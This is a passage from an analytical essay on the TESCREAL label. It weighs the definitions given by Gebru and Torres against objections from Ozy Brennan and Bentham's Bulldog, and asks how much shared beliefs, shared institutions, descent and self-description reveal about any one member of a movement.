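4. **Discriminatory attitudes.** Gebru and Torres find the prejudices of the old eugenics throughout the community, along with its fixation on IQ. Their evidence includes statements by leading figures, and Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom once sent to an Extropian mailing list.
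5. **Influence.** Billionaires who share some of these ideas have paid for much of the work on AGI.

Torres writes that the seven doctrines form "a single entity extended across time" and compares them to towns that have spread until nobody can see where one ends and the next begins. This account combines a lineage like Hull's with a chain like Eco's.

Torres gives two definitions of a "TESCREAList" in the same article. The first is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and the second is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven ideologies, 64 meet the first definition if "most" means at least four, and any two people who meet it must share at least one ideology. The second definition allows 120 combinations, so two people who meet it may share none. It also requires only a link, which is weaker than a belief. Since Torres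 regards extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, a person with one strong belief might be linked to four ideologies.

### Objections to the bundle

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label gets something right. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. But their disagreement makes sense only because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful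 name for what the two parties share.

Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of each participant. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about AI risk without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a broader attack in *Against TESCREALISM*. On descent, he says that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather would not make him one. He traces effective altruism to the philosophers Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. On shared members, he says that two groups should not be condemned together just because they often mix. On utopia, he cites Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering and who strongly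 opposes both creating digital minds and colonising space. As for influence, Democratic politics is also influential in the AI industry, and nobody includes it in the bundle.

The blogger is right that beliefs are not inherited. Hyatt studied under Agassiz but did not remain a creationist, and a movement can adopt a word from Huxley without adopting his views on breeding. But Gebru and Torres also claim that the old attitudes have survived, and the blogger's point does not refute that claim. However, quotations from famous members show only what those members think. To show that such attitudes are pervasive, Gebru and Torres would need to survey ordinary members, and preferably compare them with similar people outside the seven movements.

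Tomasik is a good counterexample to the claim that all effective altruists want a technological utopia, but it is not clear that Torres makes it. Torres has denied ever saying that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList, and accepts that some effective altruists care about neither AGI nor longtermism. Gebru and Torres write that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone in the race believes in them. This causal claim could be true even if most effective altruists only ever gave money for malaria nets.

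There is evidence for it. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start the company. Many founders and some early funders of its rival Anthropic had ties to effective altruism. Torres also notes that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations concerned with human extinction, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind.

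These facts do not show how much the ideologies mattered compared with other things. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. One such strand goes back to 1955, more than thirty years before there were any Extropians, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Torres replied that whether the account is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement so powerful and dangerous is a good reason to be upset. In this reply Torres defends the tone but does not say how much of the race the other strands explain.

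### Family disputes

In the same 2026 article, Torres answered the objection that members disagree. Torres said that the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up are having a family dispute, and called them "family members who share most everything else". Torres also includes effective accelerationism, a newer movement that began partly as a mockery of effective altruism and wants AI companies to move as fast as possible. In Torres's view, the two movements differ about timing, but both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

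Brennan partly agreed. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran", they said, and many rationalists dislike Andreessen because his views are so close to their own. But they added that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Brennan also objected to Torres describing Yudkowsky as in favour of human extinction, saying they had hardly met anyone more opposed to death. Torres thinks a future in which altered or digital beings replace humans counts as extinction, while Brennan thinks a digital copy with their memories and personality could still be the same person.

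The family comparison explains how bitter enemies can have a lot in common, but Torres needs to say what kind of disagreement would show that two groups are not related. If agreement and disagreement both count as signs of kinship, no evidence could separate them. A shared goal would be a fair test if Torres applied it to everyone. It would include Yudkowsky and the accelerationists, and exclude Tomasik and anyone who joined effective altruism only to fight malaria.

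Torres has since moved closer to treating the bundle as one movement. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* calls it a movement with a core philosophy, according to which humanity "must build AGI as quickly as possible" while keeping it under control. Yudkowsky, whom Torres has often named as a leading member, does not fit this description because he wants to stop AGI development.

### From one member to another

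A shared label makes it easy to attribute one member's views to the rest. In 2023 the writer Dave Troy argued that TESCREAL ideas were aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda, partly because he associated cosmism with Russian nationalist philosophers. But the cosmism Torres had described came from a manifesto by Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher. Even if Troy was right about the Russians, it would not follow that Goertzel agreed with them, let alone that effective altruists did. Bentham's Bulldog points out that effective altruists have mostly discussed Putin as someone whose invasion of Ukraine made the end of the world more likely.

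Members do this to each other too. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack, but on the same day Andreessen wrote that people who preach "an apocalypse cult" are responsible for their followers' violence. Even if Yudkowsky's warnings influenced the suspect, that would not show that anyone else who fears AI approves of violence.

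How far we can reason from one member to another depends on what connects them.

| Evidence | Romantics | Rationalists and postrationalists | TESCREAL | What it tells us about another member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | Strong on imagination, weak on politics | Typical views, but none required | Strong on AI and the future for some members, weak for others | That they probably hold the shared beliefs, but nothing about the rest |
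| Shared people and institutions | Circles within each country | Strong | Strong for some of the seven, weak for others | Whom they may know or depend on |
| Descent | Several sources | Mostly from LessWrong, but postrationality also from elsewhere | Clear for some links, disputed for eugenics | Which ideas they may have met, not which they kept |
| Self-description | Rare among English poets | Common | Very rare | Which group they are willing to be associated with |

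Shared beliefs are the only direct evidence of what another member thinks, and even they show only what that member probably thinks. If 80 per cent of a group hold a belief, there is a one in five chance that a member picked at random does not hold it.

Overlapping membership is much weaker evidence of shared belief than it looks. Suppose there are 100 effective altruists and 100 rationalists, 50 people are both, and 50 of the rationalists are transhumanists. If those are the same 50 people, at least half of the effective altruists are transhumanists. If they are the other 50 rationalists, there may be no transhumanists among the effective altruists. We cannot tell which without asking them. Overlap does support other conclusions, though. If the same few donors pay for several organisations, a journalist has good reason to ask whether those organisations can criticise one another freely,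 whatever their staff believe.

Self-description has a different weakness, because people may use a name as a joke or to annoy their critics. Andreessen for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, next to "cyberpunk activist". That shows he knew the word and did not mind it, but it hardly shows that he accepts all seven ideologies. Refusing the name is not decisive either, since the English poets Wellek discusses never called themselves Romantics.

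Brennan told Religion News Service that they regularly go to parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. An outsider could learn a good deal from the guest list about who knows whom, but would have to ask each guest which group they belonged to.
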